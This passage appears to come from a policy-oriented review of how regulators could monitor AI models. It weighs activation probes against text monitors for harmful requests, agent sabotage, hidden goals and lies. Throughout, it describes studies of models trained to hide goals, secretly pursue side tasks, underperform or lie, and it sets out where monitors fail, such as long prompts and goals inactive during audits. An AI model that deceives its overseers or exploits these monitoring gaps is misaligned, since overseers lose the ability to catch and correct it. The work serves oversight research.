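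The study doesn't rule out that activations contain useful information. On persuasively framed prompts, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 above that of a similar classifier using sentence embeddings, and it was higher in all 15 models. The study also didn't test probes that combine many tokens. Refusal is an odd baseline for a monitor too, because a vendor mainly needs to catch the harmful requests its model answers. Among harmful prompts that models had answered, though, the text classifier Llama Guard 3 still caught 19% at the matched rate, compared with 18% for Latent Guard applied just before the reply.

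### Measuring what activations add

A vendor that already runs a text monitor needs to know how much activations would add to it. The way to find out is to score a set of labelled cases with the text monitor, give the same monitor the probe's scores as well, and score the cases again. With both versions set to the same false-alarm rate, the added value is

recall with text and activations − recall with text alone

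*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this as the black-to-white boost, a measure that Parrack and colleagues proposed for deception probes.

Testing a text monitor and a probe separately doesn't show how many more deceptive conversations would be caught by adding the probe. Suppose the text monitor catches 600 of 1,000 deceptive conversations and the probe catches 500. If the text monitor already catches all 500 of those, the probe adds nothing. If it misses 200 of them, the pair could catch up to 800, though probably fewer, because the thresholds would have to rise to keep their combined false alarms within the limit.

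A fair comparison also requires a well-tuned text monitor. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested methods for predicting whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Probes achieved AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar material, while GPT-5.2, reading the chain of thought, did worse than guessing. But GPT-5.2 was badly tuned for the task, and one version answered "yes" every time. Across seven tasks, a simple word-frequency classifier also beat the GPT-5.2 monitors on average, so some of the signal they missed was in the text.

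Published results on detecting deception are mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes from earlier work that access to internals helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript contains enough information to determine the answer. It cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which tools that used only outputs outperformed tools that used internals.

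The best recent result for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that secretly pursued a side task. After each action, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The text monitors saw the agent's messages and tool calls but not its reasoning. The table compares the recall of the probe and the text monitors at a 1% false-alarm rate, on the same steps of BashArena, one of the two test environments.

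| Agent | Text monitor | AUROC, text | AUROC, probe | Recall, text | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 itself | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

The AUROCs are close, but the probe's recall is 15 to 44 points higher. Some of that gap may come from how the text monitors were run. They sometimes refused to read a step, or their provider blocked it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each such case as an alarm. This happened with Haiku on at most 0.6% of steps, but even that could use up much of the 1% limit on false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol could not meet the limit at all, because too many harmless steps got the maximum score or were blocked.

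The ranking also changes with the limit on false alarms. In the other environment, SHADE-Arena, Haiku could not meet a 1% limit on Nemotron-3 Ultra's steps, while the best probe caught 45.6%. At 5%, Haiku caught 88.9% and the best probe 78.9%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step is too high for live use, because the BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 66 steps. If errors were independent, a harmless run of that length would set off at least one alarm about half the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 0.48).

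These results show that a probe can replace a text monitor that has no access to the agent's reasoning, but not how much the probe would add to such a monitor or how it would compare with a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

### Gemini's probes and the argument from cost

Probes could be worth having even if they detected nothing more than text monitors do, because they take so little compute. A text monitor has to process the conversation again with another model, while a probe reuses existing activations. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers adds about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion.

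Kramár and colleagues compared two ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One used probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, and the other had a Gemini model read the prompt and classify it. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. The researchers measured accuracy with a weighted error rate that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. As a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the probe they selected for further tests and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

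A cascade uses both methods. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model reads only those the probe scores between two thresholds. One such cascade had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Long prompts were the probes' main weakness. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

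| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, using 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

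The linear probe fails because averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is about −1, so the probe misses the attack. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but dilution affects it too.

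The selected probe uses the highest score from any ten-token window, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower it. But a long harmless prompt has more windows, which makes a high score by chance more likely. One probe that took maximum scores missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The lower cost of probes explains why vendors would choose them, but it doesn't give regulators a reason to require them. A vendor that can afford to run a text monitor on all its traffic might protect users just as well. Cascades, which send only a probe's uncertain cases to a language model, also make alarm rates harder to compare. Even if every vendor used the same language model, attacks that a vendor's own probe had passed as harmless would never reach it.

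### Properties that text cannot settle

The strongest reason to examine a model's internal states is that two models can write the same words when only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models whether they had a particular hidden goal. Both denied it, but one had been trained to pursue that goal. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing a text monitor could use to identify the false denial. A probe distinguished the two denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

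Their distinction between two kinds of falsehood helps show where text is enough. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the conversation, as when an agent reports that a test passed after the log showed it failing. An introspective falsehood contradicts something the model believes but the conversation doesn't reveal.

| Property | Can outputs settle it? |
|---|---|
| A harmful request or an unsafe reply | Usually |
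| A forbidden action by an agent | Usually, if the record of tool calls is complete |
| A claim that contradicts an earlier tool result | Yes |
| A false claim about a public fact | They can show that it is false, but often not whether the model knew |
| A denial of a hidden goal | Not from the denial alone |
| Unstated awareness of being tested | Often not |

Activation probes are not yet reliable on models trained to conceal something. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or belief, such as a belief that the user is female. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, while the two activation probes scored 0.65 and 0.52. The same kinds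 of probe had scored 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell.

The comparison favoured the judge, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested larger probes on seven of these models and one of their own. AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The model they built concealed its goal from business customers and was trained to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, a probe can miss a dangerous goal that is inactive during the audit.

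One good reply from sceptics is that further outputs can expose some hidden beliefs. When each of the same eight models was asked whether it had answered truthfully, the relative probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. A vendor could share those probabilities without revealing any activations.

To label the data for testing a belief probe, researchers must already know what the model believes. They usually learn this from its reasoning, its answers to neutral questions or the way they trained it. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Probes are therefore hardest to validate on beliefs that nobody planted and that never show in the outputs, which are the beliefs a regulator would most need them to detect.

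However, a regulator that relied entirely on reasoning text could lose its best evidence after a change in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that developers have accidentally put training pressure on models' chain of thought, and that models can do more and more without writing their reasoning down.

### Evidence to require before a mandate

Before requiring internal monitors in addition to output monitors, a regulator should see a measured gain over a text monitor tuned with equal care on the same labelled examples. For agents, the text monitor should read the chain of thought wherever the vendor can supply it. Testers should fix the false-alarm limit in advance, at a level the vendor could tolerate in live use, and include both long conversations and harmless ones that look suspicious. The gain should also appear on several vendors' models, since a gain on one vendor's models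 would not justify a rule that covers every vendor.

For harmful requests, the evidence does not yet meet this standard, so a regulator would do better to require good output monitoring and let vendors use probes to reduce its cost. For sabotage by agents, the BashArena results justify a trial that adds a probe to a text monitor with access to the agent's reasoning.

Hidden goals and unstated beliefs need a different test, because the model may not write anything that reveals them to a text monitor. The regulator should ask for blind trials like those proposed for auditors' tools. These trials should include hidden goals that are active only in some situations, and compare probes with cheaper methods such as the model's own yes-or-no probabilities. Until probes pass such trials, auditors can treat their readings as a reason to investigate a model, but not as proof that it has no hidden goals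 or unstated beliefs.

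## Whether a monitor measures the same property in differently built models

The four views differ first in whether they need a property such as deception to be the same measured quantity in every model. A regulator that runs one monitor on every model needs this, because the monitor's weights must pick out the same thing in each. Under a common test, each vendor's monitor only has to match the test's labels. Auditors who build a monitor for each model need a shared definition of the property, but the models' activations don't have to share a feature. A regulator that reads only outputs doesn't have to settle the question.

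Probes for harmful requests keep most of their accuracy when researchers move them between models, which suggests that those models share something measurable. But other transfers fail, and what a regulator should conclude from a failure depends on why it happened.

### Three ways for a transfer to fail

When a monitor works on a source model but fails on a target model, the target may lack the property or represent it in a form that the mapping between the models misses. Or the target may behave differently from the source, so the same prompt has a different correct label. A regulator can usually tell these cases apart by training a new probe on the target and comparing the two models' labels.

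| What went wrong | Fresh probe on the target | The two models' labels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target lacks the property | Fails | May or may not agree | None: the monitor does not apply |
| The mapping misses the property | Works | Agree | A better mapping or a fresh probe |
| The correct label changes | Works | Disagree | Labels from the target |

A fresh probe can also fail because the target model stores the information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover, so failure does not prove that the property is absent.

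Bakker and Louizos probably found a case where a model lacks the property being measured. They moved anchored probes among three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes predict which of two answers to an MMLU question is correct. The table gives their AUROC.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
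| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The smallest model's probe scored poorly on that model but well on the larger ones, so the probe itself was sound. The smallest model probably lacks the information to answer many of the questions. That can't explain why the largest model's probe scored only 0.760 on the middle model, whose own probe scored 0.873. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes from large models may rely on distinctions that smaller models lack or encode differently.

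On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.891 on the model they came from and 0.725 after transfer. Choosing the most promising source model raised the AUROC after transfer only to 0.731. Most of the loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, where transferred probes averaged 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. This model answered only 55.8% of the two-option questions correctly, yet a probe trained on its own activations worked well, so the activations contained information that the mapping failed to transfer.

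Probes generally transferred less well to models that answered fewer questions correctly. Across 36 combinations of target model and dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the success of transferred probes was 0.976. A regulator could treat low accuracy as a warning sign that a probe may transfer poorly, but only after obtaining labelled answers from the target.

### When the correct label changes with the model

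A monitor can fail because two models behave differently, as in the case of sycophancy. Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt as positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Logistic-regression probes fell from an AUROC of 0.82 on the target model to 0.62 after transfer, and difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

To find out why, they also tested each probe on its own source model but scored it against the target's labels. This test involves no mapping, so any fall in AUROC must come from disagreement between the models' labels. Any further fall after transfer comes from the mapping, because the rotated probe no longer points in quite the right direction.

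| Prompts | Probe | Source's labels | Target's labels | After transfer | Loss due to labels | Loss due to direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Difference of means | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% | 69% |
| All 300 | Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% | 36% |
| User contradicts both models | Difference of means | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% | 2% |
| User contradicts both models | Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% | 49% |

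The lower two rows cover only prompts where both models had a chance to give in, because the user's view contradicted the answer both would otherwise have given. On these prompts, Cohen's kappa between the models' labels was 0.26, compared with 0.53 on all 300 prompts. The difference-of-means direction transferred between the models almost unchanged, but the models often gave in on different prompts.

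A perfect probe with a perfect mapping would fail in the same way. Suppose model A gives in on prompts 1 to 5 out of ten, and model B gives in on prompts 3 to 7. A probe that scores prompts 1 to 5 as 1 and the rest as 0 has an AUROC of 1.0 on model A. If the mapping preserves those scores exactly, the AUROC on model B is 0.6. The two models behave the same way on six of the ten prompts, for a kappa of 0.2.

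The exact percentages in the table deserve little weight because they come from four models and 32 claims. For difference-of-means probes on all 300 prompts, the margins of error around the median losses also include zero for both labels and direction.

### Properties of the input and properties of behaviour

Whether a request is harmful depends only on its text, so the label is the same for every model, which rules out one of the three kinds of failure. Labels for a model's behaviour, however, depend on how the vendor trained it, and two models can respond differently to a prompt even if they represent it in much the same way.

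Anchored probes that predict which option a model will choose nevertheless lost almost no performance when transferred between models, probably because the model had in effect already chosen when the probes read its activations. Detecting sycophancy requires comparing the model's answer with the one it would have given if the user had expressed no opinion, and the activations may contain only the answer it gave. Detecting deception also requires a comparison, between what a model writes and what it believes, so deception probes may transfer more like sycophancy probes than like probes that predict a choice.

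Unsafe replies, another property of behaviour, gave mixed results when Bakker and Louizos moved probes to model families outside their original pool.

| Target | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' replies were unsafe, which is about 2 to 10 cases in a test set of 200. Toxic-chat had roughly 20 cases per model, so its low figure for GPT-OSS is harder to dismiss as noise.

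The choice of source model mattered more than whether the two models came from the same family. In the original pool, probes from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876 on other models, while those from Mistral-7B averaged 0.664. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.849, and other pairs averaged 0.808. A regulator that developed its monitor on one badly chosen open model could therefore conclude that vendors' models have no common property to measure, when a different source model would have worked.

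### Why perpendicular weights prove little

If two vendors train separate probes for the same property, the probes' weights may look unrelated because the models can use different coordinates. Different coordinates also explain why probes failed when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without a mapping.

Even in shared coordinates, two probes with perpendicular weights can detect the same property. Suppose honest texts have the activation (0, 0) and deceptive ones have (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) both separate the texts perfectly. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which allows many more such probes.

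In Alpman and Altun's tests on hard and easy mathematics problems, a rotated probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC, even though its cosine with a probe trained on the target was about 0.13, an angle of roughly 83°. They also split the probe training data for a single model in half and trained a probe on each half. For probes that cancel nuisance variation, as logistic regression does, the cosine between the two was only 0.08 to 0.18. Both probes used the same model and the same definition of the property, so the angle between them can't show that they measured different things.

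Sampling noise does not explain all of the disagreement between models. Alpman and Altun estimated how closely the models' difference-of-means directions matched, after correcting for noise and for directions that the anchors don't cover. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they found 0.63 and 0.51 on the two harmful-request tasks, 0.37 on TruthfulQA and 0.21 on mathematics. A transferred probe can rank texts well while partly measuring something that is only correlated with the property, so a high AUROC is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe measures the same property in different models.

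### Architectural differences

**Width and depth.** Anchors and rotations let a regulator use one probe on models of different width and depth, and researchers have tested both methods on many pairs of such models. If a method reads only one layer, the regulator still has to choose corresponding layers. Alpman and Altun found that difference-of-means probes kept 86% of their above-chance AUROC on TruthfulQA with activations read 60% of the way through each model, but 59% with activations read halfway through. A standard would have to specify where to read activations and require a check of that point for each new design.

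Rescaling the layers helped the anchored method only slightly, so uneven activation size explains little of its weakness against rotations. Layers with large activations can dominate the method's angles, and the pattern of sizes differs between models. For example, if one layer's activation has length 1 and another's has length 10, the second accounts for 100/101 of the joined list's squared length.

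**Tokenizers and chat templates.** A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and a chat template adds markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Both affect where a monitor reads and what it averages. Suppose a harmful passage takes up 20 of a text's 200 tokens in one model and 30 of the same text's 210 tokens in another. If each token in the passage scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average scores are 0.10 and 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second model's monitor raises an alarm.

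Reading a single activation at the end of the prompt avoids this problem, and many of the successful transfers did this. Alpman and Altun used each model's own template but fixed the date that the Llama and OLMo templates include. A standard would also need to specify that date. Neither transfer study isolated the effect of the tokenizer.

The mapping tolerates imprecise matches. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match anchors between models using only the distances among the anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes still kept more than 90% of their AUROC.

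**Mixture-of-experts routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Two similar texts can pass through different experts, which might disturb the similarities that a mapping relies on. GPT-OSS-20B is the only mixture-of-experts model among the external targets that Bakker and Louizos tested. Transferred probes predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on it, close to guessing, while probes trained on the model itself scored 0.787. Routing may be the cause, but GPT-OSS also differs from the source models in its training and other parts of its design. Transferred probes for correct answers to trivia questions reached 0.944 on the same model, so routing doesn't block transfer in general. A better test would compare models that differ only in whether they use experts.

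**Hybrid attention.** Standard attention gives a model access to every earlier token. Some newer models replace it in many layers with a Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. A monitor that reads only the current token's activation could miss something stored in that summary. Alpman and Altun had no special difficulty with Qwen3.5-9B, which uses this hybrid design. Probes rotated into it from other models typically scored 0.961 on XSTest and 0.852 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.978 and 0.875 for probes trained on it directly. But the prompts had at most 448 tokens, and a running summary differs most from full attention in long conversations. Probes trained directly on Kimi K3, which also uses Gated DeltaNets, did well in the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, so the design doesn't prevent monitoring of longer agent runs.

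### Reasoning without text

Monitors are harder to standardize for models that reason internally. A latent-reasoning model feeds activations back into itself instead of writing a chain of thought. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token. If the number of passes varies between prompts, "60% of the way through the model" no longer identifies a fixed point. The anchors may also go through a different number of passes from the text the regulator wants to monitor. A probe that averages over written tokens would miss any steps that produce no tokens. None of the transfer experiments discussed here included a model that reasons internally.

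These designs would weaken text monitors as well. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this risk by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written chain of thought. This depth limits how many steps of reasoning, each depending on the one before, a model can carry out unseen.

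Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a stricter rule for which steps count as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text or code. Its developers must not have expanded the output beyond ordinary tokens or trained the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

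L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds, since each round halves how many are left.

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Writing a long chain of thought doesn't change this, because each written token ends the stretch of opaque computation. Running all the layers four times per token would raise the depth to 10,496, and a thousand steps of latent reasoning would raise it to about 2.6 million.

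The result can depend heavily on which steps a researcher accepts as interpretable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines a block of draft text over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if researchers can't interpret the intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to report the spread of depths across their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, perhaps by interviewing employees, so companies would not have to reveal the architectures. Redwood Research also wants companies to share evidence about how well people can monitor their models, and to publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. It suggests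 stating each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, computed the same way, to give the figures a common reference, which activation monitors still lack.

OpenAI has already made one statement of this kind. Sheffield and colleagues report that the company's chief scientist said the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also note that Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than its predecessors', for reasons that remain unclear.

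Depth would help a regulator decide when to recheck monitors. A sharp increase would mean that text monitors might capture less of the model's reasoning and that earlier tests of activation monitors might no longer apply. But depth does not measure whether a probe works. It also does not guarantee that a model's reasoning is readable, because it stays the same if ordinary training garbles the chain of thought.

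### Updates to a single vendor's model

Monitors decay even when a model is only updated, which should be the mildest case because the architecture and tokenizer usually stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The study covered 2,520 cases, each a different combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

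Compressing the weights to fewer digits reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additional matrices, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when it started from a compressed model.

Some monitors were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, probes for personal information in prompts dropped by that much in 57% of cases. Probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from similar safe ones did so in 8% of cases, even though some of the updates retrained the models' refusals. The practical damage was also greater than the changes in AUROC suggested. For harmful-request probes, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

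The updated models generally still encoded the property. Probes retrained on them recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction more than it had erased the information. Duan also tried realigning the updated activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, and this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. A vendor could therefore fix many outdated monitors without new labels, provided that it checks them after every round of fine-tuning. It could first check the monitors most likely to fail, since Duan found that information available before an update helps predict which ones will.

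Anchored probes seem to degrade less than ordinary probes when a model is fine-tuned. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse unsafe requests, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. Running the anchors again through the updated model brought no consistent benefit and nearly doubled the loss in two settings. For a small update, a regulator should test both the old and the new anchor readings on labelled texts before choosing between them.

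When a vendor replaces its model entirely, the regulator needs a new mapping. Mapping from the original source model each time would be better than passing the monitor from one generation to the next. Alpman and Altun moved probes through an intermediate model using two separate sets of anchors. The typical result was nearly as good as direct transfer, but the worst kept only 47% of direct transfer's above-chance AUROC.

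### Evidence for a shared measurand

Before treating two models' readings as measurements of the same property, a regulator should check that a probe trained separately on each model works there, and that the labels for both models follow the same definition. If the property is a behaviour, the labels must come from what each model did. A probe trained on either model should then also work when transferred to the other, with similar recall at the same false-alarm rate.

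Even a probe that transfers well between models may be tracking something that accompanies the property rather than the property itself. Similarly, before 1993, some laboratories reported all haemoglobin with glucose attached instead of HbA1c alone, two different quantities that presumably rose and fell together in most patients. A check for deception monitors would use cases that separate deception from what usually accompanies it, such as fiction, role play and honest mistakes. Monitors in both models should treat these cases the same way, and their scores should agree on each case as well as on average.

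A stricter test is to push the target model's activations along the mapped direction. If the two models represent a property in the same way, this should change the target's behaviour much as it does the source's. Alpman and Altun tried writing rotated activations or weights back into a running model, but preliminary experiments failed criteria they had set in advance. They therefore limit their claims to reading activations. A monitor only has to read activations, so this failure doesn't rule out a shared monitor, but it is evidence against the models representing these properties in the same way.

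Harmful requests come closest to meeting these conditions, because the labels don't depend on the model and probes transfer well between several model families. No one has run an equivalent test for deception. Until someone does, a regulator that runs one deception monitor on two vendors' models should assume that it may be measuring a different property in each.

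## What could serve as the reference standard

To check what a monitor detects, a regulator needs test cases with known answers. A cook can check a kitchen scale with a 500 g weight because laboratories have measured that weight with other instruments. No independent instrument shows that a model is deceiving someone. A transcript can show that a model wrote something false, but deception also depends on what the model believed, which is harder to establish.

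A set of labelled lies can fail as a reference standard because some labels are wrong. Even if every label is correct, the set can fail if its lies are so unlike those in ordinary use that a monitor's score on it poorly predicts the monitor's performance in ordinary use.

### Commutability

A reference material is commutable only if the readings that different instruments give for it are related in the same way as their readings for real samples. The frozen blood that gave misleading readings on some portable HbA1c devices was not commutable.

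Suppose deception monitors on two vendors' models each catch 85% of the lies in a reference set, but in ordinary use one catches 80% and the other 30%. A regulator that relied on the set would treat their readings as interchangeable, even though the first monitor would flag far more lies if both models lied equally often.

Similarly, the two probes that Cooney and colleagues tested ranked differently on prompted lies than on trained ones. One was trained on true and false statements written under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on models' answers when asked whether they had just lied. The first did better on prompted lies but worse on trained ones, so anyone who used prompted lies to choose between them would have picked the worse probe for trained lies.

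The probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender, as they had trained some other models to do. The first probe was near chance even on these prompted lies, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The second still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on trained lies. A single equation like the one that links the two HbA1c scales could not convert both probes' scores on prompted lies into scores on trained lies.

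### Five candidates and their labels

Researchers have used five main kinds of reference standard for deception. They overlap, since a single data set can use pressure to produce lies and a separate measurement of belief to label them.

| Candidate | Where the label comes from | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | The instruction, ideally with a check that the model knows the truth | The model may be playing a role, with nobody misled |
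| Lies under pressure or in games | A change from the answer the model gives without pressure | The pressure may have changed the model's mind |
| Model organisms | The behaviour that researchers trained into the model | The model may have learned a reflex, or sincerely believe what it says |
| Judge labels | Another model's reading of the transcript | The judge can't see beliefs and may share the monitor's errors |
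| Statements against a measured belief | Repeated questions in a neutral setting | The belief may change with the context |

**Instructed lies** are the easiest to produce. For their prompted test, Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They warn that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the false belief. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, objects that some instructed lies would not deceive anyone. In one reply that the benchmark Liars' Bench counts as deceptive, the model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise", and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

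**Lies under pressure** are closer to the cases that worry regulators. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions for which a model chose the same option every time. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another option, and labelled the reply deceptive if the model switched. But some hints referred to an answer key, and a model could switch honestly if it treated the key as reliable.

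**Model organisms** could serve as a reference standard because researchers know what they trained the models to do, but that doesn't establish what the models believe. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

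One check is to set tasks where the hidden belief matters but nobody asks about it. For instance, the French translation of "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, an earlier model trained to believe that its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. Scores of 100% aren't expected, because a model can often answer correctly without using the belief.

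**Judge labels** are cheap enough for very large sets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used data that GPT-4o had labelled honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and removed the ambiguous replies. Removing them makes a test easier than real traffic, which includes ambiguous replies. Judges also disagree. In Li and colleagues' eleven-gate study, average agreement on sycophancy was low.

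A judge can even be right for a reason that won't hold for every model. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply apologizing for not knowing the answer. The reply is false for the first group and true for the second, but nothing in the text shows which is which. Three judges still separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a smaller model could answer each question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. They would be wrong about a model whose vendor had trained it to forget hazardous material.

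**Statements that contradict a model's measured belief** come closest to the usual definition of a lie. They take more work than labelling statements true or false and assuming that the model knows which is which. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested that assumption. Lu had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Lu fitted activation directions only to correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then tested them on answers in the other subject that the model had misjudged. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected.

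Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. If a reference set for lie detection were labelled by factual truth, honest mistakes would be labelled as lies, and a monitor that correctly ignored them would score lower.

### Liars' Bench and the lies that probes miss

Liars' Bench, released in 2025, labels a response a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, measured as what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark has seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models. Two of the datasets come from model organisms, one that hides its knowledge of the user's gender and one that answers falsely when a trigger appears.

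The benchmark's standard probe is trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and reads activations from layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at layer 40, the middle of the model. The table gives AUROC for both.

| What the model lies about | Lies in the dataset | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
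| Facts, on instruction | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | Not given | 0.45 | 0.52 |

An AUROC of 0.12 means the probe usually scored honest answers above lies. Moving it to layer 40 appears to fix its detection of false denials of knowledge but breaks its detection of lies about insider trading. The averages over the first five rows, 0.68 and 0.78, don't show either reversal.

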